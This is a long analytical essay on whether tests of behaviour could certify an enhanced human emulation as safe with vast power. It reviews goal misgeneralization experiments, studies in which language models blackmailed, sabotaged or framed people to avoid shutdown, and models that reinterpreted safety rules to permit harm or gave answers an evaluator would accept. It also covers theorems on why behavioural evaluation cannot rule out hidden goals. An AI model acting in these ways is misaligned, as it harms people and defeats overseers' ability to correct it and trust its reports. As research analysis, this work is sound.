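The agent might also have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The agent's movements therefore followed a different proxy from its evaluations. Anyone who had inferred its goal from the critic would have mispredicted what it did, and other forecasts of conduct from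 a mind's internal workings could fail in the same way.

Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A little variety helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent learned to head for the top right corner when the cheese was always there, and it still used location as a proxy when the cheese was placed in different spots around that corner, unless the area they covered was quite large.

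Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost any real task meets both conditions. Whether a learner picks up the proxy depends on what is easy for it to learn, and proxies are often simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback.

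### Proxies that fail because the agent succeeds

In CoinRun the researchers moved the coin, but some agents change their conditions themselves. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points by collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which had experienced some time without monsters, did not make this mistake.

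Another agent earned points by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every one.

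In Langosco and colleagues' version, an agent earned points by opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

These games resemble the case of a powerful emulation more closely than CoinRun does. A decent politician may spend thirty years gathering allies, money and security to do good with them. All three are scarce at human scale, so it makes sense to keep gathering them, and an observer can't easily tell whether the politician wants them for their own sake. Someone with vast power would have plenty of all three and might have no enemies left. But if they had come to want security for its own sake, they would keep seeking more of it at everyone else's expense.

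### Kindness among equals

Kind conduct brings approval and return favours, and it keeps people out of trouble. Among people of roughly equal power, someone who cares about others will therefore often act the same way as someone who only wants those benefits. The two begin to act differently once they no longer need other people. The table shows whether each motive favours kind conduct in three situations.

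| Motive | Keeping a promise to a colleague | Giving anonymously to a stranger | Ruling people who can neither help nor threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wish for approval | Yes | No | Only if their opinion still matters |
| Hope of return favours | Yes | No | No |
| Fear of penalties | Yes | No | No |

A comment under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an online conversation from 2021, gives a pessimistic view of which motive dominates. According to the comment, "human friendliness is in large part instrumental", a way of co-operating with people of similar power, and it often breaks down when somebody acquires a lot of power. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated typical human friendliness would turn unfriendly as it grew powerful, even if nobody manipulated it and it never modified itself. Issawiki quotes the comment without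 naming its writer, and the quoted passage gives no evidence, so the view is best treated as a hypothesis.

Calling kindness "instrumental" could mean two things. Someone may be kind because they expect to gain from it, in which case they should stop when the gains stop. Or kindness may have evolved, or taken hold in childhood, because it brought gains, while the adult now simply cares about other people. Langosco and colleagues make a similar point about evolution, which selects for reproductive success but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have, and who still cared about love after contraception arrived. If kindness is like this, goal misgeneralization works in the certifier's favour. A person who goes on being kind to people who can do nothing for them is like the agent that keeps running right after the coin has moved, except that the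 person's persistence is desirable.

If most friendliness were calculated, it should fall as soon as other people lose the power to reward or punish. The evidence on power fits this only in part. In Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, the leaders with the most power decided anonymously, and about a fifth still took nothing extra from their followers. Wei and Jiao found no significant link between power and helping. People also nurse dying relatives who will never do the same for them. The treatment of animals is less encouraging, because many people dislike cruelty to animals and support laws against it, but most also eat meat. This suggests that their concern for the powerless is real but gives way when it would mean giving up something they enjoy.

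So the hypothesis is plausible for much ordinary friendliness but wrong as a claim about all of it. It also concerns typical people, and nobody would choose a typical person for emulation. But the people in all these observations would need others again the next day, and an emulation with vast powers might not.

Records of good behaviour do little to distinguish the two kinds of kindness. Children who have to be in bed by eight and are told not to hit people may obey both rules equally well at seven. As adults, most of them feel no guilt about staying up late, because they kept the bedtime rule only for as long as their parents enforced it, but most still think it is wrong to hit people.

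In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of levels made a large difference, and the agent still earned 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it lay. People surely go unobserved on more than 2% of occasions, so they have plenty of chances to learn that kindness isn't the same as approval. But nobody rewards a kindness that nobody sees, and people who get away with something selfish keep what they gained. On the occasions that separate concern for others from its proxies, people tend to be rewarded for following the proxies. They therefore have to learn the difference some other way, perhaps from sympathy or from what their parents told them about why a rule matters.

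Even sincere kindness may not make an agent safe with vast power. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith describes a tendency in thinking about AI risk to call more and more agents misaligned, including humans. By this standard, an agent is misaligned if nobody should trust it to optimise the universe hard according to the values it would hold on reflection. A pleasant neighbour could fail that test. A comment under *Just Imitate Humans?* adds that imitations of humans would share whatever makes humans unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Testers can't simply create those circumstances to see how a system would behave. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky says it is difficult to train a system where misaligned thinking is safe and then rely on it where such thinking is dangerous.

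### Changing one trait and measuring twenty-four

Moral enhancement would presumably start with particular traits, such as honesty or patience, so it matters what happens to the others. In 240 runs on three language models, Hunter and colleagues tried to strengthen one trait at a time, using instructions, a few examples, reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning (further training) on fifty sample answers. A separate model then scored the results on all 24 traits. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change.

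To test whether human psychology could predict the side effects of fine-tuning, Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to recall how strongly those traits go together in people. Forecasts based on these figures correlated with the actual side effects at only about .32. The correlation was .58 for forecasts that ignored which trait was the target and assumed that all fine-tuning pushes a model in much the same directions, and .71 for forecasts based on the results of the same training on other models.

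Training for some admirable traits had unpleasant side effects in all three models. Fine-tuning for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56, in units that are roughly standard deviations. Training for rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training for co-operation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. These figures call for some caution because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, part of each effect may be the general drift that most training causes, and the sample answers may have carried cues about other traits.

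The experiment also doesn't show that a more virtuous emulation would be more spiteful, because it used language models and the correlation of .32 relied on a model's memory of psychological research. Better data on human traits would not remove the underlying difficulty. Psychologists get those correlations by comparing different people, while an enhancer would be changing one person. Taller people weigh more on average, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, and the same precaution would apply to every enhancement of an emulation.

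### Teaching the answers and teaching the reasons

A trained improvement may not hold up outside the training conditions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime, for example to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

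Training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits, however. The improvement generalized better when the model was trained on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant, which was never tempted itself, gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of these conversations worked as well on the original test as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misconduct stayed at 19% when no model rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave.

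A good test result is therefore stronger evidence if the training looked nothing like the test. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model would do harm in situations their evaluations miss.

Learners given the same lessons can also generalize differently if they were taught different reasons for them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a small language model documents explaining certain cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained them by the view that affordable things are better, and the other's by a preference for things associated with America. Both copies then trained on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and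 cultural questions. Someone who had seen only their cheese preferences would have thought the two copies had the same values.

Li and colleagues also applied the method to dilemmas about self-preservation. In two larger models, explanatory documents followed by examples of good conduct lowered misconduct from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. The documents or the examples alone reduced it far less. They also compared ways of writing rules. After learning bare rules, one of the models reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

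The wartime rescuers whom the Oliners interviewed may offer a human parallel. They were more likely than non-rescuers to remember their parents explaining the rules. Those memories were decades old, so the parallel is only suggestive. Still, it gives testers a reason to ask how a person came to behave well, in addition to examining their conduct.

### Why some values carried over and others did not

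OpenAI has published results that seem to conflict. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third trained on neither set. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on these documents behaved about equally well, and on one benchmark the model trained on the bad examples did better. When the models had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

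Three months later, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They mixed a small amount of practice in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating, the resulting model outscored a comparison model with the same amount of training. Practice limited to conversations about health improved conduct in other fields, and practice that left out health and science still improved answers about health. The model was also harder to push towards harmful behaviour with hostile instructions. It resisted harmful fine-tuning better too, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference.

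The successful model may have done better because it practised good conduct and received feedback on it, while the unsuccessful one only read stories. This can't be the whole answer, because Kutasov and colleagues lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% using only documents, stories and some general training in conversation. But their documents described a whole character and its reasons, while OpenAI's mostly described choices in particular scenarios. Li and colleagues' finding that explanations and examples worked far better together also fits both of OpenAI's results. The teams used different models and tests, though, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

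A good score can also reflect only a narrow improvement. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas brought the blackmail rate of one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models did. Even the encouraging results are limited to human scale. A model that learns honesty from medical conversations and applies it to programming has generalized from one ordinary subject to another. The benchmarks test conversations and office tasks, and nothing in them resembles ruling people who cannot resist.

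### Older motives and labels

An enhanced emulation would already have a history before it was enhanced. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 simple agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then learned to find a second object. When offered pairs of unfamiliar objects, the agents chose so consistently that a single ranking for each agent predicted which object it would pick more often in about 90% of new pairs. Consistent, purposeful conduct in new conditions is therefore not evidence that an agent has the intended purpose.

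The agents kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for colours and shapes that no longer mattered. If both objects had the same shape, the agents came to prefer that shape more strongly and learned to value the new colour much less than they otherwise would have. A maze agent is very different from a person, but it is easy to imagine the same mechanism in one. Suppose somebody is already kind because they want approval, and enhancers reward them for acting kindly. The old motive produces all the kind acts the enhancers ask for, so there is little pressure for a new one to develop.

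Good conduct can also depend on a label. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small language model to play two characters with equal probability. One character answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse, although the questions were the same. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, even though the model still had the knowledge to answer them. In another version the labels were years. After training on questions labelled 2025, the model did poorly on those labelled 2026, and training on 2026 fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027.

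Barzdukas and colleagues built these failures deliberately, so their results show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Kutasov and colleagues noticed a similar pattern that nobody had built in: in one test of sabotage, an older Claude model behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. A person's scruples may be tied in a similar way to a role or to a sense of who they are. An emulation that has a thousand copies and has lived for several centuries might no longer think of itself as the person who made the original promises.

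### How far the comparison holds

One good reason not to treat a human candidate like a CoinRun agent is that nobody trained the original person on the certifier's tests. Forty years of decent behaviour towards family, colleagues and strangers is therefore better evidence than equally good behaviour from a model that had practised on similar cases. But the person did learn from other people's approval, and the certifiers would have much the same ideas about what deserves it.

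People can also reflect on their motives. The CoinRun agent could not examine its goal, whereas someone who notices that they are generous only in company may be ashamed and change. The success of teaching reasons to language models gives this argument some support. But reflection needs accurate self-knowledge, and far more of Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's students expected to refuse an unethical request than actually refused one when they faced it alone. People can also use reflection to make excuses, much as one of Li and colleagues' models interpreted its safety rules as permission.

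The biggest difference is that humans are a well-known species. Which proxy a learner picks up depends on what it finds easy to learn, and nobody knows this in advance for a new kind of AI. For people, parents and novelists have long been collecting evidence. We know that humans readily become attached to their children and readily come to enjoy being obeyed. A tester can look specifically for enjoyment of being obeyed, though nobody has seen how strong it becomes when obedience is total and lasts for centuries.

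Enhancement weakens all three arguments, because an enhanced mind has been altered to score well. An operator who keeps whichever edits score better on a set of dilemmas is training the emulation on those dilemmas, even if the original person never saw them. The danger is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose each edit's effect on the score is the sum of a real change in character, with a standard deviation of 1, and a change that shows up only on tests of this kind, with a standard deviation of s. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of the winning edit's gain that is real is on average

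1 / (1 + s²)

With s = 2, only a fifth of the gain in score reflects better character. The best of 100 edits would raise the score by about 5.6 and character by about 1.1. The best of 10,000 would raise the score by 8.6 and character by 1.7, so a longer search widens the gap between the emulation's score and its actual character.

Enhancers could guard against this by holding back some tests and never using them to choose edits, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their separate audits. These tests would expose an emulation that had merely learned the dilemmas, but because they too would be at human scale, they would miss a proxy that produces good conduct in every human-scale situation, such as a wish to be well thought of by one's equals. If the edits are extensive, an unenhanced candidate with a long record in ordinary life may deserve more trust than an enhanced one with a higher score.

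## What observed behaviour can and cannot prove

Testers who distrust a candidate's score could ask for a longer record, harder tests or better statistics. Several recent theorems show how much any of these could achieve if testers see only a mind's actions and their consequences.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats two hypotheses about an AI as equivalent under a set of tests if both predict the same results with the same probabilities. The results then cannot favour either hypothesis, even if the two predict opposite conduct elsewhere. Good results therefore show only that the AI is one of a group of possible AIs that would have done equally well. The paper's theorem concerns AIs whose behaviour varies with signs of testing, whether they exploit those signs or are merely sensitive to them. The theorem makes precise the suspicion that a record of good conduct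 is necessary but not sufficient, but it does not settle how much a given record can rule out.

### An inner model that the observer cannot see

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) answers that question for an agent that uses a model of the world to predict the result of each decision, then takes the decision with the best predicted result on average, where results are scored from 0 to 1. The observer sees decisions, circumstances and results, but not the model. The agent need not contain anything that looks like a model, as long as it acts as if it had one, as capable minds probably do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long, many-step goals has a model of its surroundings encoded in its choices, but not that it plans with that model. *General agents contain world models,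 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents, to agents that choose partly at random, and to surroundings that are partly hidden.

Bellot and colleagues start with assumptions that favour the observer. The observer knows the agent's goal, because the record includes the scores the agent is trying to raise. The agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the recorded conditions, a property they call grounding. The observer also has unlimited data, so watching the agent for longer in the same conditions would add nothing.

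The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its new patients also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of its earlier patients had naturally. The table lists five equally common types of patient, who differ in ways nobody can observe, and shows whether each treatment works for each type. The last two columns show predictions from two inner models the AI might have.

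| Patient type | Already at the fixed level? | On record | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Only A works | Only A works | Only A works |
| 2 | No | Only A works | Neither works | Only B works |
| 3 | No | Only B works | Only A works | Only B works |
| 4 | Yes | Both work | Both work | Both work |
| 5 | No | Neither works | Only A works | Only B works |

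Both models reproduce the record exactly. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't affect, and different ones for the other types, whom nobody has seen at that level. In the first model, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The AI will therefore prescribe A if it has the first model and B if it has the second, but watching it treat its earlier patients can't show which one it has.

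Suppose everyone knows that an emulation has good goals. It wants people to flourish, and it has learned in ordinary life that consulting them works better than overruling them. Once it has vast power and runs a thousand times faster than they do, it might still believe this, or it might conclude that waiting for their answers lets people die. Everything it did at human scale is consistent with either belief.

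### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in new conditions if an observer can rule out at least one decision, because every inner model that fits the agent's observed behaviour ranks some other decision above it. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability would be enough for a certificate if the dangerous decision were the one ruled out.

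Their Theorem 1 applies when somebody sets a condition z from outside, as the second drug does. For a decision d, let p be the probability in the record that z holds, and q the probability that z holds together with a particular context, meaning whatever the agent knows about the situation when it decides. Let m be the average score when both hold. The same letters with a star belong to another decision, d\*. The observer can rule out d\* in that context if and only if some d satisfies

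m·q / (q + 1 − p) − (m\*·q\* + 1 − p\*) / (q\* + 1 − p\*) > 0

In the simplest case there is no context, so q equals p and both denominators equal 1. Suppose also that z is equally common under both decisions, so that p\* equals p. It is then easy to see where the formula comes from. In a share p of the cases on record, z held, and the agent's model has to agree with the record, so it gives d an average score of m and d\* an average of m\*. In the other 1 − p, z did not hold, and the model can predict anything at all about what would have happened if it had. The prediction least favourable to d is that d would have scored 0 in all of those cases and d\* would have scored 1. If D stands for m − m\*, the lead that d had on record when z held, the smallest lead the agent might expect d to have in the new conditions is

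p·m − [p·m\* + (1 − p)] = pD − (1 − p)

The observer can rule out d\* only if this is above zero, which means that pD must be greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + D)

For the medical AI, p is 0.4. Among patients already at the fixed level, A worked for both types and B for one of the two, so D is 0.5. The smallest possible lead of A over B is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, which matches both the figure Bellot and colleagues report and A's lead in the second model. The smallest possible lead of B over A is −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

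If D is 1, meaning that one decision always succeeded and the other always failed when z held, then z must have held in more than half of the record. If D is 0.5, z must have held in more than two-thirds. If most of the record has to come from a time when the candidate already had vast power, a certifier can't issue the certificate before handing the power over.

For a mind that nobody has observed with vast power, p is zero. The term pD disappears, and the lead of one decision over another could be anything from −1 to 1, as if nobody had watched the mind at all. Without some further assumption, eighty years of blameless conduct would not rule out any decision. A little exposure to the new conditions hardly changes this. If they make up 1% of the record and D is 1, the lead could still be as low as −0.98. Because the theorem holds in both directions, no other analysis of the same record could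 do better.

### Vague warnings and separate experiments

The medical AI knew what the second drug would do, but Theorem 3 covers an agent that knows only that some part of its surroundings will change, not how. The observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains, because the agent has to fill in the missing details and the observer can't see how it does so. A doctor who hears only that blood pressure follows a different pattern at a new hospital could imagine a pattern in which treatment A always fails, or one in which it always works.

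Even partial information helps. If the AI learns that 90% of its new patients will have the blood pressure that 40% used to have, its expected lead for A over B among those patients can't be lower than about −0.55. Telling an emulation only that it will soon be very powerful leaves it in the doctor's position. It would be better to specify its powers exactly, both in the certificate and to the emulation.

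Theorem 2 covers records from several environments, including some where experimenters have already imposed part of the new conditions. Suppose the new situation combines two conditions, each of which held independently in 80% of ordinary life, and D is 0.5 throughout. Both conditions held together 64% of the time, so the smallest possible lead is 0.32 − 0.36 = −0.04, and the observer cannot rule out any decision. If experimenters impose one of the conditions, the other still holds 80% of the time. The smallest possible lead is then 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and the observer can rule out the worse decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such an environment never loosens the bounds.

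But this works only if the remaining conditions sometimes occur in the experiment without being imposed, and great speed and copying never do. If testers imposed each of the emulation's six new conditions separately, p for the full combination would still be zero, and the lead could still be anything from −1 to 1.

### When the goal is unknown too

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy for the recorded score instead. Suppose the medical AI uses its own measure of health, which agrees with the recorded test at least 90% of the time when that test shows a patient is healthy. The table compares the smallest possible leads under different assumptions about what the observer knows.

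| What the observer knows about the medical AI | Smallest lead of A over B | Smallest lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal, and that its beliefs match the record | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its goal, and that its beliefs nearly match the record | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| That its beliefs match the record and its goal usually agrees with good results | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| That its beliefs match the record, but nothing about its goal | −1 | −1 |

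The figures in the third row are 0.9 times the share of recorded cases in which the condition held and the treatment worked, minus 1, so they can never be above zero, even if the condition held in every recorded case. The link between the goals runs only one way, so the AI's own measure might also be high for patients the test shows to be ill. Similarly, someone who is pleased whenever other people do well could also be pleased by things that harm them. To rule out any decision, testers would have to know both that a candidate values other people's good and that it does not also value something that harms them.

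Two goals can also require the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same ways of acting are best for both in every training condition. In CoinRun, the goals of getting the coin and running to the right came close to meeting this definition.

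Friedl and colleagues' results cover training strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. An agent is robustly capable if it acts as well as possible in every condition in a given set. A strategy is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. They prove that when training is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very bad results outside training, such a strategy may produce an agent with the second goal. Their proof considers an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. Because the goals are ambiguous in training, that agent also performs perfectly there, so the developers have no grounds for expecting the strategy to reject it.

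They apply this to honesty. Developers want an AI to report what it believes, including about things they can't check, and an evaluator grades its answers. If the evaluator never makes a mistake during training but would make some elsewhere, the AI may learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent learns to answer this way. The result bears on any plan to interview an emulation about how it would treat people who could not resist it. Testers can't check its answer to that question, and where they can check, an emulation that has learned to give answers they would accept sounds just like an honest one.

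These proofs show what may happen but give no probability for it. They also don't cover strategies that favour some capable agents over others, for instance by examining the agents' internal workings. An emulation begins as a particular human being, and a few edits won't turn it into any capable agent whatsoever, so its makers' strategy probably does favour some agents over others. To rely on this, the makers would need to know which characters their edits can produce.

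Observed behaviour cannot establish some aspects of character, even in familiar conditions. On one account of fairness, an agent is fair to a person if it believes its decision would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any pattern of conduct is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense, and also with the agent believing there is a large gap between the two outcomes. An observer therefore can never conclude from conduct alone that an agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

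### Possible and probable

One objection is that these theorems all concern worst cases. A kind person's behaviour is consistent with some inner model that would lead them to commit atrocities if they gained power, but we don't normally conclude that kind people are likely to do so. Bellot and colleagues note that their bounds cover every possibility without considering how likely each one is, which they call a possible limitation.

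Weighing the possibilities requires probabilities, and Bayes' rule shows where these come from:

(odds after seeing the record) = (odds before) × P(record | stays decent) / P(record | turns bad)

Suppose testers start with odds of 99 to 1 that a candidate would stay decent with vast power rather than turn bad. If someone who would stay decent has a 90% chance of producing a good record at human scale, and someone who would turn bad has a 30% chance, a good record raises the odds to 297 to 1. The record is evidence because many people who would abuse great power have already abused a little. But some of them would behave impeccably at human scale, and they are as likely to produce a good record as people who would stay decent. However good the record is, it doesn't change the odds that the candidate is decent rather than one of these people.

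The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers from the theorems that disaster is likely. It gives less support to the certificate. The record excludes people who would have given themselves away, but any remaining confidence rests on what the testers already believed about human beings, and nobody has checked those beliefs against a case of vast power and speed. That might not matter for ordinary purposes, but even odds of 297 to 1 would be uncomfortable if nobody could take the powers back.

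Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to worst-case guarantees on different grounds in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that every imperfect agent in a broad class will fail badly at some sufficiently long goal. A guarantee covering every goal would therefore be unattainable, and would not distinguish a failure that matters from one that doesn't. They propose certifying an agent's understanding of one step at a time, such as logging in to a website to buy something.

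Testers can estimate the chance of success an agent is counting on at a given step by offering it a choice between two goals that require slightly different numbers of successes in n attempts. They repeat this with different numbers and take the estimate from the point where the agent's choice switches. If n is 49 and the agent does at least 95% as well as possible on these goals, the estimate is within 0.025 of the true chance.

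A certificate for an emulation could cover separate pieces in the same way. It might show that the emulation understands the effects of a tax rise but not of making a thousand copies of itself. That would be more useful than a single verdict on its character. But the method measures understanding, not goodness. It also requires testers to compare the agent's estimate of its chance of success with the true chance, which nobody knows for steps that only a very powerful mind could take. Lu and colleagues also prove that any model of the world reconstructed from the agent's behaviour will differ somewhat from reality outside the certified pieces.

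### People who do not maximise

Another objection is that human beings don't calculate the best average result and act on it. This is true, but it mostly makes them harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues allow for it by supposing that an agent reliably prefers one decision to another only if its expected lead is greater than some amount λ. In the simple case the requirement becomes

p > (1 + λ) / (1 + D)

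With D at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, the share of the record that must come from the new conditions rises from 67% to 73%.

Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour is much harder if nobody knows how that person falls short of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into action. The same behaviour could come from someone who wants a thing and pursues it sensibly, someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards, or someone who has no goal and simply acts that way. Observing more situations does not settle which explanation is right, and neither does preferring the simplest one, because the backwards version is about as simple as the sensible one. They conclude that anyone who infers goals from conduct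 must add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make such inferences and often agree, so they evidently share many of these assumptions.

The backwards planner is an extreme philosophical example, but milder cases matter for an emulation. Two men could have the same record of broken promises, one because he is forgetful and easily distracted and the other because he doesn't much care about keeping them. If both became emulations with perfect memories and a subjective week to consider every decision, the forgetful man would probably become reliable and the other would not.

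Some people refuse certain acts whatever consequences they expect. Bellot and colleagues mention an AI trained never to choose a harmful action, however good the predicted result, and say that this would change what an observer could predict. It could make prediction much easier, because if a person would never kill to keep power, their beliefs about what killing would achieve don't affect whether they would do it. But someone who has never killed might still make an exception in a situation they haven't faced, so testers would still have to show that the refusal is unconditional.

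### Which assumptions narrow the possibilities

The best objection relies on common knowledge about human minds. Nobody has seen a particular friend on the Moon, so p is zero, yet anyone who knows her can rightly be confident that she wouldn't murder her companions there for fun. We have good reason to think that affection and conscience don't depend on gravity, so we can use her conduct on Earth to predict her conduct on the Moon. The theorems don't rule this out, since they cover only what follows from behaviour without such knowledge. Defenders of the certificate therefore have to show that character doesn't change with vast power and speed either.

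The case that character measured at human scale predicts conduct is good when only speed changes. A brain model that carries out the same steps a thousand times faster has the same thoughts, provided that everything it perceives also speeds up a thousandfold. If it deals with ordinary humans, however, it has to wait for them, and its experience then differs from anything the original person went through. The case is weaker for power, because experiments on leaders and followers suggest that conduct does depend on power, at least in some people.

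If the record contains a few cases of the new condition, the most useful assumption is that no hidden factor links the condition to the outcome. Those cases are then a fair sample, and D is the best estimate of the lead. If D is 0.5 and the condition occurs in 1% of cases, the lead could be anywhere from −0.985 to 0.995 without the assumption. With the assumption, it is 0.5, apart from sampling error. The way to support this assumption is to assign the condition at random, as very close elections roughly do for politicians. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that a recorded factor accounts for the link, also tightens the bounds.

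When p is zero, testers have no sample, so they need an assumption about how quickly a mind's preferences can change as conditions change. Suppose they could show that a tenfold increase in power never lowers the lead of the better decision by more than ε. Going from three followers to the world's eight billion people takes about 9.4 tenfold increases, so an initial lead of 0.5 would be guaranteed to survive only if ε were below about 0.053. The experiments that compared one follower with three covered less than half of one tenfold increase, and their results conflicted on whether the number of followers mattered. Measurements over a wider range could support a limit on ε at the levels tested, but a mind might still change abruptly beyond them.

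Assumptions about the candidate's beliefs are easier to support than assumptions about its goals. Testers can check beliefs by asking for forecasts and comparing them with events. For goals, they can look for times when the person was kind against their own interests and won no approval for it, and they can ask how the person came to care about others. With an emulation, they could also examine the brain model itself, which the theorems on behaviour do not cover. They would first have to know which features of a brain distinguish concern for other people from a desire for their approval, and they would have to learn this from people whose motives they had already identified by other means.

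## Testing copies under simulated and gradually increased power

The theorems on observed behaviour limit prediction most when nobody has seen the mind in the new conditions. Testers can do little about that with a human candidate, because they can't give a person vast power as a trial and then take it back. An emulation, however, could rule a simulated world without harming anybody outside it. In principle, this would let testers observe its conduct in the new conditions instead of extrapolating to them.

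### One mind, many trials

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed subjecting copies of an emulation to "exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations" and inspection of their software to learn their loyalties. Copies from one saved state start with the same motives, so results from some also apply to the rest, at least until their experiences make their motives diverge. Shulman mainly wanted to know how large groups of copies might come to work, and even die, for a shared cause. He noted that such a group could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, so the tests would serve whatever aims the testers had. He suggested steering the first emulations towards benevolence through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

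The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a mind's values may not separate easily from the rest of it. Making human minds more loyal would therefore probably weaken something else in them, such as mental agility.

Psychologists who study power compare leaders who have many followers with other leaders who have few, so they never learn what the same leader would have done with a different number. Copying would solve this problem. Testers could start two copies of an emulation from the same saved state, put one in charge of a village and the other in charge of a continent, and repeat the comparison with thousands of small variations. Any consistent difference would come from the power, and it would describe this particular mind rather than the average participant in a study. The testers could also run all 64 combinations of the six changed conditions and check which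 of the three accounts of power fits the candidate.

Speed is easy to simulate, because slowing the simulated surroundings a thousandfold feels the same to the copy as speeding up its mind. A very long life is harder, because one copy has to live through all of it. A thousand-year reign takes a calendar year even at 1,000 times human speed. Testers can't split the reign among a thousand copies, because they want to know how the later centuries affect a copy that has lived through the earlier ones.

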